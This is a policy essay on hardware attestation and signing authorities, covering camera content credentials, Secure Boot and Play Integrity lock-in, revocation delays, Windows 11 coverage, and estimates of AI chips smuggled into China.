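Camera makers and AI companies have adopted a similar system for pictures. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for "content credentials", which record where a piece of media came from. A camera hashes the photo and details such as the time, signs the result and attaches its certificate. Editing programs can add signed records of their changes, and AI image generators can use the same format to mark their output as AI-made. A valid credential identifies the signer but doesn't prove that the scene wasn't staged.

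Nikon introduced C2PA image signing on its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault in it eight days later (Nikon, 2025). The photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken, and later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

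The pug image still passed, because the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user turned that check on. When Horshack did, the image failed as it should. Nikon could do little about this, since other people maintain the tools. The web's concentration of power looks like an advantage here, because four browser makers can protect nearly everyone with an update, while nobody can update every tool that checks photos.

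Revocation also harms honest photographers more than honest websites. A website can replace its certificate, but a photographer can't retake a news picture. Nikon told customers that the credentials on their existing photos, including genuine ones, no longer proved anything.

Sometimes the camera maker also checks the photos. In May 2026 Canon began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates for its cameras, adds timestamps and verifies a picture's history (Canon, 2026). If a Canon model had a fault like Nikon's, Canon would have to decide whether to reject its own customers' photos. Because the standard is open, a newspaper could still check the photos with another company's tool.

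Laws are starting to rely on such marks. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated media in a form that machines can detect. A 2025 California law will require large online platforms to tell users about the origin data in posted files, starting in January 2027. From 2028, it will also require new camera models to offer such marking. Neither law depends on C2PA alone, but C2PA is the obvious candidate for meeting both. As more people come to depend on the marks, a mass revocation like Nikon's will become harder to carry out, much as Symantec was harder to drop than DigiNotar.

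### One company as authority and verifier

Nvidia certifies the keys in its AI chips, signs their firmware and runs a service that checks their reports. A customer can use another company's checking service, but that service still depends on Nvidia's certificates and on Nvidia's account of which firmware is genuine. A verifier that lost confidence in Nvidia would have to reject all of its chips, and few customers or governments could do without them.

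| | Web certificates | Content credentials | AI-chip attestation | Expiring chip licences, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see everything the authority signs? | Yes, in public logs | No | No | Not in the basic designs |
| Can the user choose another authority? | Yes, often in minutes | Rarely, for a camera | No | Only if the chip accepts several |
| Who does the checking? | The browser | Many separate tools | Nvidia, the customer or a third party | The chip |
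| Can the verifier drop a bad authority? | Yes, with an update | Yes, if the tool checks | Only by rejecting the maker's chips | Not if the key is permanent |

Expiring licences are the hardest case, because the provider's public key is permanent. This stops an owner from substituting a different key, but it also means nobody can remove the provider, whereas browser makers needed only a software update to remove DigiNotar. If a thief stole the matching private key, the chips would keep accepting the thief's licences for as long as the chips worked.

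Even if nobody steals the signing keys, the company holding them might not use them honestly. O'Gara and colleagues mention that chipmakers might want these controls for commercial reasons, such as stopping customers from using cheaper gaming chips for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms. A chipmaker that issued licences for a government could be tempted to enforce its own terms too, and a chip's owner might not be able to tell which rule led to a refusal.

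O'Gara and colleagues leave open how several parties might issue licences together. That would prevent one company from acting alone, but it might also let each party block the others. The web's use of public logs looks easier to copy. Apple publishes a log of the software on the servers that run its cloud AI features, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. If AI chips accepted only logged firmware, Nvidia couldn't secretly sign a special version for one customer's chips. A foreign government could then check that its chips were running the same firmware as everyone else's, but it would still have to find out what that firmware did.

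Logging would do less for licences. A log records what an authority signs, so it could expose a licence the provider issued in secret but not its refusal to issue one. On the web a refusal usually matters little because another authority will issue the certificate, but the owner of a chip with one permanent key has no other authority to ask.

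## Vendor lock-in: who gains when only approved software runs

An owner who can't turn to another signing authority also has little bargaining power over price. Economists call it lock-in when customers stay with a supplier because leaving would cost too much, even if a rival's product is just as good. Anderson thought lock-in would be Microsoft's biggest gain from trusted computing, ahead of films, music and even fighting piracy.

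### The law firm and its thousand clients

Anderson took his first premise from economists who study software. They had concluded that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. Suppose a law firm would have to spend \$40,000 on retraining and converting files to leave Microsoft Office for OpenOffice, a free rival. Microsoft can charge the firm up to \$40,000 in total, in today's money, before leaving pays. At 10% interest that is \$4,000 a year. If $s_i$ is the switching cost of customer $i$, the company's value is roughly

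$$V \approx \sum_i s_i,$$

so 10,000 such firms are worth about \$400 million to Microsoft.

The second premise is that trusted computing raises those costs. Anderson imagined the same law firm five years later, holding protected documents from a thousand clients. To open them in OpenOffice, the firm would need a signed permission from every client, and some would never reply. If each permission took \$100 of staff time, switching would cost \$140,000 and Microsoft could charge \$14,000 a year.

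Anderson's third premise is that a company in a maturing market can grow faster than that market only by locking its customers in more tightly. Microsoft would therefore use the new tools to do so.

The first premise is a fair rule of thumb, with what Anderson called "ifs and buts". It assumes the rival is equally good and charges little more than its costs, so it leaves out customers who stay because they prefer the product. The second is arithmetically sound. The third turned out wrong for Office documents. Microsoft never tied ordinary Office files to the TPM, and in 2008, when the law firm in Anderson's example should have been locked in, the Office file format became an international standard that rivals could use. Companies did protect some documents, but mostly for use among their own staff. Microsoft had also just lost a long competition case in Europe, which probably made such an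 obvious form of lock-in look unwise, a possibility Anderson had allowed for.

### Linux on Windows 8 PCs

The next dispute was about which operating systems a PC would start. In September 2011 Matthew Garrett, then at the Linux company Red Hat, noticed that new PCs would need Secure Boot switched on to carry the Windows 8 logo. If a manufacturer installed only its own keys and Microsoft's, the PC would not start Linux. Linux had no central authority to provide a single key, and few manufacturers would add a separate one for every distributor.

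Microsoft replied that manufacturers could decide whether to let owners switch Secure Boot off. Critics still worried that a manufacturer might leave the switch out to save a little work. The Free Software Foundation collected tens of thousands of signatures. That December Microsoft settled the matter for ordinary PCs by publishing certification rules that required manufacturers to let anyone sitting at the machine turn Secure Boot off or install different keys.

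Linux distributors still didn't want newcomers to have to change firmware settings before they could try Linux. In 2012 the Fedora project decided to pay a one-off \$99 for access to Microsoft's signing service. This led to shim, a signed loader that lets a distributor update the rest of its system without asking Microsoft each time. A Spanish Linux users' group complained to the European Commission in 2013, but the Commission opened no case.

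Secure Boot added at most a few minutes to the job of switching an ordinary PC to Linux. The distributors' dependence on Microsoft was more serious. In 2015, Microsoft's rules for Windows 10 let manufacturers remove the option to turn Secure Boot off, although most kept it. In 2022, some new Lenovo laptops rejected shim until the owner changed a setting, because Microsoft required that default for a line of high-security PCs. In August 2024, a Windows update meant to block vulnerable boot loaders stopped Linux from starting on many PCs that had both systems installed. Microsoft had said the update would skip those PCs, and it did not release a full fix until May 2025. Nothing suggests that Microsoft meant the update to harm Linux, but Linux users had to find a workaround or wait for a competitor to correct its mistake.

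### Windows RT

For tablets with ARM processors, the type used in phones, the December 2011 rules instead required manufacturers to prevent owners from switching Secure Boot off or adding keys. These tablets ran Windows RT, which Microsoft launched in October 2012. Apart from Microsoft's own programs, owners could install only apps from Microsoft's store. Mozilla complained that it couldn't build a version of Firefox with the same access to the system as Microsoft's browser.

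The tablets sold badly, and in July 2013 Microsoft wrote off \$900 million on unsold stock and parts. The shortage of apps probably hurt sales more than the lock did, since people were buying iPads that were just as locked. Microsoft ended security updates for Windows RT in January 2023. Owners then had no supported way to install another operating system, whereas the owner of an old PC can switch to Linux when updates end.

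Microsoft guaranteed that owners could run unapproved software on PCs, where it had about 90% of the market and had already faced competition authorities, but refused to allow it on tablets, where it had almost no customers to exploit. Fear of regulators seems to explain the difference better than any view about owners' rights.

### Google's list of acceptable phones

In 2003 Anderson wondered whether it might be inconvenient, ten years later, to shop online without a trusted PC. Something similar happened, but later than that and on phones. Android is open source, so anyone can build an independent version, such as GrapheneOS, which focuses on security, or LineageOS, which is popular for keeping old phones in use. Some apps won't run on either.

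Most of those apps rely on Google's Play Integrity service, which replaced an older one called SafetyNet. An app asks for a check, the phone gathers evidence about itself, and Google's servers return a signed verdict to the company behind the app. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three grades for recent phones:

- "Basic" means that the check happened on a physical Android device, whatever software it runs.
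- "Device" means that the phone has a locked boot loader and runs a certified manufacturer's version of Android.
- "Strong" adds a security update within the past year.

GrapheneOS can't get the second grade because Google hasn't certified it, while a phone running certified Android can get it even after three years without an update. That supports the complaint in GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* that apps requiring this grade are "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security".

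Google responds that Play Integrity blocks nobody, because each app's developer decides what to do with the verdict. Certification also provides some information about a phone, since certified phones have passed hundreds of compatibility tests. Google has suggested that apps using these features see 80% less unauthorised use (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026, *AttestLens*), although the difference may partly reflect which companies adopt them.

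As an alternative, a bank could already accept GrapheneOS by adding its keys to a list, because the phone's security hardware can sign a report that identifies the operating system. Google confirms that any developer may do this. But somebody has to examine GrapheneOS first, and Schoen warned in 2004 that proving a new platform's security to a verifier could cost millions of dollars. A bank with a few hundred customers on GrapheneOS has little reason to spend anything. A free and convenient service with Google's list built in is therefore enough to create lock-in, even if Google never planned it.

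Since May 2025, on recent phones, an app can get the "strong" grade only if Google Play installed or updated it. This rule is harder to explain on security grounds, because whether a phone has its security updates doesn't depend on where an app came from. A developer who uses another store can no longer tell from the grade whether a phone has those updates.

### How many apps refuse?

MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps, collected in April 2025, for references to either Google service. About 90% had none. Play Integrity appeared in roughly 9% of apps with at least a million downloads and 2.5% of banking apps. Many references came from third-party code, and an app that contains one doesn't necessarily block any users. But the sample included many old apps, so references may be more common among apps that people still use.

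Even a small share of apps refusing to run on independent versions of Android can keep people on certified ones. If 2% of apps refuse and somebody depends on 20 apps, the chance that at least one refuses is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, and that one might be their banking app. In 2026, GrapheneOS users could no longer control their cars through Volkswagen's app, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). The wiki also reports that the Android app for the EU's digital identity wallet enforced Play Integrity, which shut out GrapheneOS users. Governments can thus strengthen a private company's control without passing a law to do so.

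Complaints have achieved little so far. One user posted the European Commission's reply, which thanked them for the information and announced no case (*I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*). In November 2026 GrapheneOS alleged that Google had threatened the app licences of phone makers that worked with the project, and said it wanted to speak to the US Justice Department (Rudra, 2026, *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*). These are only allegations, and Motorola has agreed to support GrapheneOS anyway. But the alleged conduct resembles what the Commission punished in 2018, when it found that Google's licences stopped manufacturers from selling phones with independent versions of Android. The EU's top court upheld that decision and a €4.1 billion fine in July 2026 (Law360, *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*).

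Some European companies have proposed their own checking scheme, Unified Attestation. GrapheneOS objects to this too, because the list of approved software would just pass from Google to phone vendors (PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026)).

### Android developer verification

Play Integrity affects which phones can run an app, while a newer Google rule affects which apps a certified phone will install. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register and prove their identity, even if they never used its store. Frey (2025) defended the rule on security grounds in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, writing that scammers were hiding behind false names and returning with a new app each time Google removed one. Frey also reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware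 from internet sources than on Google Play, and compared the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the rule.

By March 2026 Google had raised the figure to over 90 times (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). Either number is a good reason to worry about apps from unknown sources, but they don't measure how much malware an identity check would stop. A criminal might register under a stolen identity, though needing a new one after each ban would slow them down.

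Opponents feared the rule would harm volunteers who publish free apps anonymously, as well as F-Droid, a store that distributes such apps. The European Pirate Party (2026) asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on dominant technology platforms. The opposing campaign Keep Android Open says the rule will apply to every device "with no opt-out".

Google kept two ways to install unregistered apps on Android, either with a cable and developer tools or through an "advanced flow" on the phone itself. The advanced flow requires the owner to change a setting, confirm that nobody is applying pressure, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Simons 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The wait is meant to stop scammers who talk victims through an installation by phone. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to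 20 devices without showing government ID.

The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google will start extending it worldwide in January 2027. For phone owners it is still a default rather than a control function, because they can override it and keep using the phone normally. It is much stricter for developers, because few people will wait a day to install an unregistered app they have never tried. Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of installations. Meanwhile, Google was losing control elsewhere, having begun to carry rival app stores inside Google Play after a long dispute with Epic Games (Liu and Gedlu, 2026, in *Challengers Approach*), but developers in those stores must still register with Google.

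### What Lexmark's rivals won

Lexmark, a printer maker, sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to return the empties. A chip on the cartridge made the printer reject refills. When Static Control sold a substitute chip to refilling companies, Lexmark sued in 2002 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and at first won an order stopping the sales.

An appeal court lifted the order in 2004. It held that the chip didn't control access to the printer's software in the sense the Act meant, because anyone who bought a printer could read that software. The court compared this to locking a house's back door when the front door has no lock. Lexmark then turned to patents, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2017, holding that a company's patent rights in a cartridge end once it sells the cartridge.

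Rivals had won the right to make compatible cartridges, but Lexmark didn't have to make it easy. Other manufacturers kept using technical locks, and in 2016 HP printers began rejecting some rivals' cartridges because of code in a firmware update. The right to imitate is even less useful against a digital signature. Static Control could study Lexmark's chip and build one that produced the correct responses, but a rival can't work out a private signing key by studying a device that holds only the public one.

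Competition law can go further and order a company to help its competitors. In its 2004 decision against Microsoft, the European Commission required the company to tell rivals how Windows servers communicate. Microsoft lost its appeal in 2007, and the volunteers behind Samba then obtained the documents for €10,000, more than three years after the decision. Schoen thought attestation would make this kind of help from the larger company necessary, and that nobody would volunteer it.

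The Commission is trying something similar with Android. In July 2026 it ordered Google to open 11 features to competing AI services (European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*). This might let phone owners summon ChatGPT by voice. Google is challenging the order in court. The law allows Google to protect the system's integrity, and the Wolters Kluwer legal commentary *Keeping the gate* argues that the decision gives Google back some of the control it took away.

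Any such case depends on how a court defines the market. Schoen noted in 2004 that some people cared about competition between printers, while others cared about competition between cartridges for Lexmark printers. Buyers of AI chips could face the same argument over whether checking Nvidia's chips is a separate market from selling them.

### Nvidia's advantage under a mandate

Estimates for 2024 and 2025 mostly gave Nvidia between 60% and 90% of the market for AI chips, depending partly on whether they counted the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Customers already face high switching costs because so much AI software uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. Attestation adds to these costs because a hospital that has built its checks around Nvidia's reports, for example, would have to redo them for AMD's. The added cost is probably minor compared with CUDA's, and many customers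 stay because the chips are good. The market is also growing quickly, so by Anderson's third premise Nvidia has less reason to extract more money from existing customers than Microsoft had in 2003.

A government mandate could change that, mainly through fixed costs. Suppose a tracking feature costs \$50 million to develop and get approved. A company that sells five million chips would spend \$10 per chip, while a start-up that sells 20,000 would spend \$2,500 per chip, about 8% of the price of a \$30,000 chip. If Commerce accepted audits instead, as the House version of the Chip Security Act would allow, the start-up could avoid most of that cost.

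Approval may matter more than cost. Officials would naturally start with the most common chips, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already in use. Even if nobody in government favoured Nvidia, a rival would then have to show that its system was as good while its customers waited for export licences. Schoen described this as a vicious cycle, in which poor support makes a minority platform even less popular.

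The same mandate could instead weaken Nvidia's position if it required open interfaces. Nvidia's chips already report their state in a published industry format, so the format isn't the main obstacle. A useful rule would make every chipmaker publish the values that approved firmware should produce, and let owners choose any qualified verifier. An owner could then use one verifier for chips from several makers. The rule could also require a public log like the ones for web certificates. The experience with Microsoft suggests including these requirements in the original rule, because the competition case took years and the market changed in the meantime.

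### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Two projects publish open designs for the root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. It is a small block that companies build into a larger processor, where it measures firmware at start-up and signs reports. Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit, started OpenTitan, announced in 2019. Its first design was a standalone chip, closer to a TPM, which the Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend using one of the two for flexHEG's guarantee processor.

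A free design would reduce the start-up's \$50 million cost, though by how much depends on the cost of approval. If several makers used Caliptra, regulators could examine the block once and a verifier could reuse much of its checking software. Outsiders could also look for flaws in the design before anybody relied on it. But a flaw they missed could cause a class break across several companies' chips instead of just one company's.

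Neither project determines who holds the keys. Nvidia could adopt Caliptra and still certify every chip and sign all its firmware, and the rest of the GPU would remain closed.

OpenTitan and Caliptra both give the owner a role that today's GPUs lack. OpenTitan lets a new owner install its own key for software that runs after the manufacturer's first boot stages. Caliptra can require the owner's signature on firmware as well as the manufacturer's. A cloud company could withhold its signature from an update it hadn't examined, including one that added a new restriction, but it still couldn't run firmware the manufacturer hadn't signed.

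## Coverage gaps: the machines that controls do not reach

A free design like Caliptra does nothing for the chips already in data centres, and a cloud company's right to refuse an update matters only if somebody there examines updates. Coverage is the share of relevant machines on which a control is present, switched on, checked and up to date. It is the product of four smaller shares:

$$\text{coverage} = p \times s \times k \times u$$

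Here $p$ is the share of machines that have the feature, $s$ the share of those with it switched on, $k$ the share of those that a verifier checks, and $u$ the share of those that are up to date.

If 90% of PCs have the feature, 80% of those have it switched on, a verifier checks half of those, and 90% of the checked PCs are up to date, coverage is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%. Putting the feature in every PC would raise coverage only to 36%, whereas checking every PC that has it switched on would raise it to 65%. A law that requires new hardware raises only $p$, the share of PCs that have the feature.

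The product also treats all machines alike, but the ones left out are rarely a random sample. An honest owner may lack a control because the PC is old. Someone with a reason to avoid the control will look for a machine without it, so coverage is usually lower than average among the people it targets.

### The PCs that Windows 11 left behind

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would need a TPM 2.0, firmware capable of Secure Boot, and a processor from about 2018 or later. A PC could still run Windows 11 with Secure Boot switched off, so the rule raised $p$ for Secure Boot without guaranteeing $s$.

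That autumn Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking office equipment, checked about 30 million Windows devices. Just over half passed the TPM test and about 44% passed the processor test, so the processor rule excluded more PCs than the TPM rule did. The market researcher Canalys estimated in 2023 that 240 million PCs might be scrapped because they couldn't run Windows 11.

Owners also found ways around Windows 11's TPM 2.0 requirement. Microsoft documented a setting that let people upgrade PCs with the older TPM 1.2, then removed the instructions in 2025. Third-party tools skip the check altogether. The Windows version is therefore only a rough guide to a PC's hardware, since some Windows 11 PCs lack TPM 2.0 and many Windows 10 PCs have it because of the 2016 certification rules.

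Windows 10's share of Windows desktops is still the best public record of how slowly PCs turn over. TechSpot's *Windows 10 holds strong* cites figures from the web-traffic firm StatCounter that put the share at 67.95% at the end of 2022 and 67.42% a year later, when Windows 11 had been out for two years. *Nearly half of all desktop PCs now run Windows 11* (Knight, 2025) reports that it was still 45.65% in August 2025, weeks before Microsoft ended normal support on 14 October. By October 2026 it had fallen to 25.22%, according to WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026).

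Other counts differ. Hale (2026), in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*, put Windows 10's share at 16.9% in July 2026, while the StatCounter numbers in WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) imply about 30% for August. With roughly 1.4 billion Windows PCs in use, the difference is more than 180 million machines. WinFuture warns readers to treat the StatCounter shares as a rough guide. Since these estimates for Windows 10 PCs differ by a factor of nearly two, estimates of hidden AI chips deserve at least as much caution.

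Explanations for the recent fall differ too. 十三号胡同 (2026), in *Windows 11全球桌面份额达74.20%创历史新高，全面主导操作系统生态*, attributes it to new hardware, as PCs without TPM 2.0 or Secure Boot go out of use. But WinFuture notes that third-quarter PC sales were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, so many people who moved to Windows 11 that autumn probably upgraded PCs that already qualified. The remaining Windows 10 users will increasingly be people whose PCs don't qualify. Microsoft has extended free security updates for home users of Windows 10 until 12 October 2027, which protects these people but also lets them keep their old PCs longer.

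A verifier that controls something owners want can raise coverage by refusing access to machines that fail its check. Activision needs a working TPM only in the PCs of people who play ranked matches, and it gets that by keeping other PCs out of those matches. It loses customers this way. About 22.5% of gamers still used Windows 10 in October 2026, according to 十三号胡同, though many of their PCs would pass the check. An AI developer could do something similar by releasing a model only to chips that prove their state. A government looking for a secret training run can't use this method, because the people behind the run aren't asking the government for anything.

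### Why revoking a bad boot loader takes years

A machine can also drop out of coverage without anyone altering it. Secure Boot depends on an up-to-date forbidden list, because a boot loader with a serious flaw still carries a valid signature until someone revokes it.

In July 2020 the security firm Eclypsium announced BootHole, a flaw in the boot loader that most Linux systems use. It let an attacker who already controlled a PC run unapproved code before the operating system started, even with Secure Boot on. PCs that had run only Windows were affected too, because their firmware accepted the same signed files. Developers could fix the boot loader quickly, but blocking the old versions meant adding three certificates and 150 hashes to Secure Boot's forbidden list. These took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes PCs typically reserve for the list, so three more incidents of that size would have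 exceeded the space. Some of the first fixes left Linux machines unable to start, and Microsoft did not begin sending the new list through Windows Update until January 2021.

Linux developers and Microsoft then devised a more compact method, in which one short entry rules out every version older than a given number. This method could still block a boot loader that an owner needed. A Windows update that used it stopped Linux from starting on many PCs in August 2024.

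Delays in revoking vulnerable software left PCs exposed to the BlackLotus malware. Criminals were selling it for \$5,000 by late 2022, and in March 2023 the security company ESET confirmed that it could defeat Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC. Microsoft had fixed the flaw BlackLotus exploited more than a year earlier but had not revoked the vulnerable version, so PCs still accepted it. Microsoft released a broader revocation in May 2023 but left it off by default. In 2024 it said it would not enforce the revocation before January 2026.

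Microsoft had a good reason to wait, because the revocation would also have stopped older installation discs, recovery drives and backups from starting, and an owner might have discovered this only after a disk failed. Google faced much the same problem with Symantec's certificates, but websites could replace those in advance, whereas nobody can update a recovery disc that has already been made.

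The forbidden list did not protect machines against PKfail. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that manufacturers had shipped hundreds of PC and server models with platform keys meant only for testing, some of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST". One of the private keys had leaked online, and anyone who holds a platform key can change who may edit the lists. Only new firmware from the manufacturer can fix the problem, and the oldest affected firmware dated from 2012 and was long out of support.

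Microsoft says that every Windows device since Secure Boot's introduction has carried the same set of certificates, issued in 2011. The certificate for signing changes to the lists expired on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' boot loaders on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own boot loader on 19 October. The old flawed boot loaders can still run after these dates, because PC firmware generally doesn't check whether a certificate has expired when it verifies a signature.

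A PC that missed the replacement Secure Boot certificates still starts but gets no new revocations. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), it also misses fixes for the Windows boot manager and protection against newly found ways to bypass BitLocker, though ordinary Windows updates still install. Most home PCs get the new certificates automatically, but some first need new firmware from the manufacturer, which may exist only for models still under support. Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that Microsoft blocked the automatic update on some Windows 11 PCs in July 2026, after the first certificates had expired, because it was failing.

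A PC in this state correctly reports that Secure Boot is on. A verifier that checks only that setting will accept the PC, while a more thorough one will also check the lists recorded in the TPM's register 7. But if the more thorough verifier rejects every outdated PC, it locks out honest owners whose manufacturers stopped supporting their PCs.

AI chips with expiring licences would have the opposite problem, because a chip stops working when its licence expires. That design keeps $u$ close to 100% among the machines still running by shutting down any that missed an update, whatever the reason.

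### How quickly new AI chips would outnumber old ones

The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that new features could spread through it much sooner than they did through PCs. Suppose installed computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year and, from today, every new chip has the control. If the stock today is $S$, then after $t$ years it is $S g^t$. If nobody retires a chip, $S$ of that still lacks the control, so the covered share is

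$$1 - \frac{S}{S g^t} = 1 - g^{-t}.$$

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Data Insights* in November 2026 that computing capacity was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. The group estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so growth has been slowing. The table therefore includes a much lower rate for comparison.

| Years after every new chip has the control | Covered share if $g = 2.6$ | Covered share if $g = 1.5$ |
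|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 33% |
| 2 | 85% | 56% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% |

Aarne and colleagues allowed four years for enough new chips to come into use. That estimate looks cautious at the current growth rate and about right if growth slows sharply.

The number of PCs in use hardly grows, so with PCs nearly all the change comes from scrapping old ones. If owners scrap a fraction $r$ of the old machines each year, the covered share becomes

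$$1 - \left(\frac{1-r}{g}\right)^t.$$

With no growth ($g = 1$) and one PC in six scrapped each year, coverage reaches 60% after five years and 84% after ten. At today's growth rate, coverage of AI chips would pass 60% within the first year. The formula also assumes that every new machine has the feature from the start. Business PCs began to include TPMs around 2003, but Microsoft did not require them in new consumer models until 2016. That delay accounts for most of the two decades that coverage took on PCs.

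Newer chips do more computing, so total computing power can grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. An inspector who counts chips would find lower coverage than the table suggests, but computing power is the better measure for training runs.

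A bigger weakness is that the formula gives only the share of the stock that is covered. The uncovered stock $S$ never shrinks in it, even as that share rises. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock equal to roughly 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 10,000 H100s are enough to reach the EU's training threshold in about a month. $S$ also grows while new hardware is being developed. At 2.6 times a year, it would grow about fourfold in 18 months and about 46-fold in four years, the low and high ends of Aarne and colleagues' range for development time.

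Controls that need only new software avoid that wait, since they can run on chips customers already own. Their weakness is that few of those chips are checked. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs in November 2026. Even if each of those matched two and a half H100s, together they would equal only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Counting smuggled chips

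Smuggled chips are the clearest case of machines that have the necessary features but escape the check. A smuggled H100 contains the same kind of keys as any other H100 and can sign the same reports, but its owner has no reason to submit them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, concludes that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent measures computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. These amount to about 466,000 actual chips and provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

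Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases accounted for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power, and many of the allegations had not been proven in court. Epoch AI then discounted for false reports and for chips that never arrived, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

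Then they looked at the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. They estimated the number of active vendors and how much each sold, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The total was about 700,000 chips.

The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the detection rate. If all the allegations were true, the 282,000 H100-equivalents they cover would imply a total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at 10%. Jacob Feldgoise compared smuggling to an iceberg, telling Tavenner that nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. Epoch AI's two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on press reports and some cases appear in both.

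Earlier estimates were lower but had similarly wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a possible range of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s (CNAS 2025). The center called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

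Trade statistics also provide evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded \$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only \$0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest indictment, the \$3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so this gap suggests smuggling but doesn't measure it. Still, several imperfect methods all point to at least 100,000 smuggled chips, and no comparable evidence points to a trivial amount.

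### Other makers' chips and rented ones

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. A control that only Nvidia adopts therefore starts with $p$ not much above 0.6. Google's share may be growing. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s. That is about three times Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI computing power smuggled into China in two years. However, many of these TPUs go to a few large, well-known companies that a regulator can ask for records.

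Chinese-made chips are a more lasting gap, because Beijing wants chips that Washington can't control. They still lag behind Western chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them, but says they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost. It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A data centre that previously held the record had the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s. If Colossus 2 is at least that big, Horinger has the capacity of at least 49,000 H100s, and could in theory reach a fixed threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in about six days.

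Renting computing power avoids the question of who made the chip. When Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, US export rules generally allowed a Chinese company to use a data centre in Malaysia, subject to some restrictions on users and uses. Epoch AI therefore left such use out of its estimate. The Commerce Department's November rule now requires a licence for large-scale use of this kind. A location check can't help enforce that rule, because the chip is where the exporter said it would be.

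Customer records might cover machines that hardware controls do not reach. Cloud companies already keep billing information such as chip-hours, power and network traffic. Ansari rates this as currently deployable and identity checks on customers as near-term. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme the US government can't know how China uses computing power or how people get round the existing rules.

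A customer could escape notice by splitting the work into smaller jobs, much as people make many small deposits to stay under a bank reporting limit. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations and could in theory have been divided into 58 jobs of $10^{22}$. If 58 providers each ran one, each would see only a modest job, and only a body that collected all their records could add them up. Software that recognises AI training from its power and network use has reached 95% accuracy in tests, which would still mean 500 errors across 10,000 jobs, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

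### Models that need fewer chips

Coverage can fall even if no chip moves, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves each year. A stock of uncovered chips that could train one model with that ability a month today could train eight a month in three years. If those chips made up all of the world's computing power today, and the total grew 2.6-fold each year, their share would fall to 6% over the same period.

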